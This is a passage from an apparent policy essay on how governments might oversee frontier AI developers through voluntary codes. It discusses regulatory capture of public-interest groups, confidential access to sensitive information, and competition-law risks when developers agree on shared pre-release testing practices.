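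A firm can also capture the group, whose staff may come to value their access or hope for jobs with developers. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups challenge for the seat, so that a firm that won over one group would soon have to win over its replacement. They also wanted the group's members to have access to its information. That is hard to reconcile with AI security, because a developer will not let thousands of members read about an unfixed weakness. If only one engineer may read the logs, rival groups cannot easily tell whether she is doing her job.

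Officials could reduce the problem by giving seats to two groups with different funders, limiting their terms and barring their representatives from working for developers for a while afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised the opposite risk, that a group might be so keen on punishment that it destroys useful cooperation. Under a voluntary code, such a group could drive away signatories.

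The EU has adopted part of the idea for industrial pollution. Under the 2024 revision of its Industrial Emissions Directive, environmental groups that sign a confidentiality agreement can see sensitive business information in the Seville process, while rival companies cannot. The rule is too new to have much of a record.

### When rivals agree on common practices

The EU rule keeps rivals out partly because of competition law, which also limits what AI developers may agree among themselves. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. If five developers agreed not to release any model without 20 days of outside testing, a customer could accuse them of colluding to delay their products.

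Safety might not be a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A testing rule restricts competition less directly than a ban on bidding, so a court might well accept it, but developers could not be sure.

American antitrust law allows companies to lobby together for a rule, even one that would hurt a competitor. But companies cannot assume that a private agreement is legal because officials encouraged it. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had schemed to raise prices were not immune just because officials knew of the scheme or tacitly approved it. Officials can reduce the risk of an illegal agreement by discussing costs and release dates with one developer at a time, and by deciding the terms of the code themselves.

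Competition law can also stop companies from agreeing to do too little. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, at technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. AI developers could do something similar if they treated a code's 20 days of testing as a maximum, so a code should leave every signatory free to test for longer.

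Openness also reduces the legal risk. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat shared standards more favourably when any competitor can take part, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to comply. A closed meeting of the market leaders would be unlikely to meet the first two conditions.

American law offers firmer protection to companies that accept supervision. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and give those who follow it a defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials must monitor the meetings and keep records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency published such an agreement in August 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during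 the pandemic. Frontier developers could compare testing methods under a similar agreement with less fear of a lawsuit, if they accepted the same supervision.
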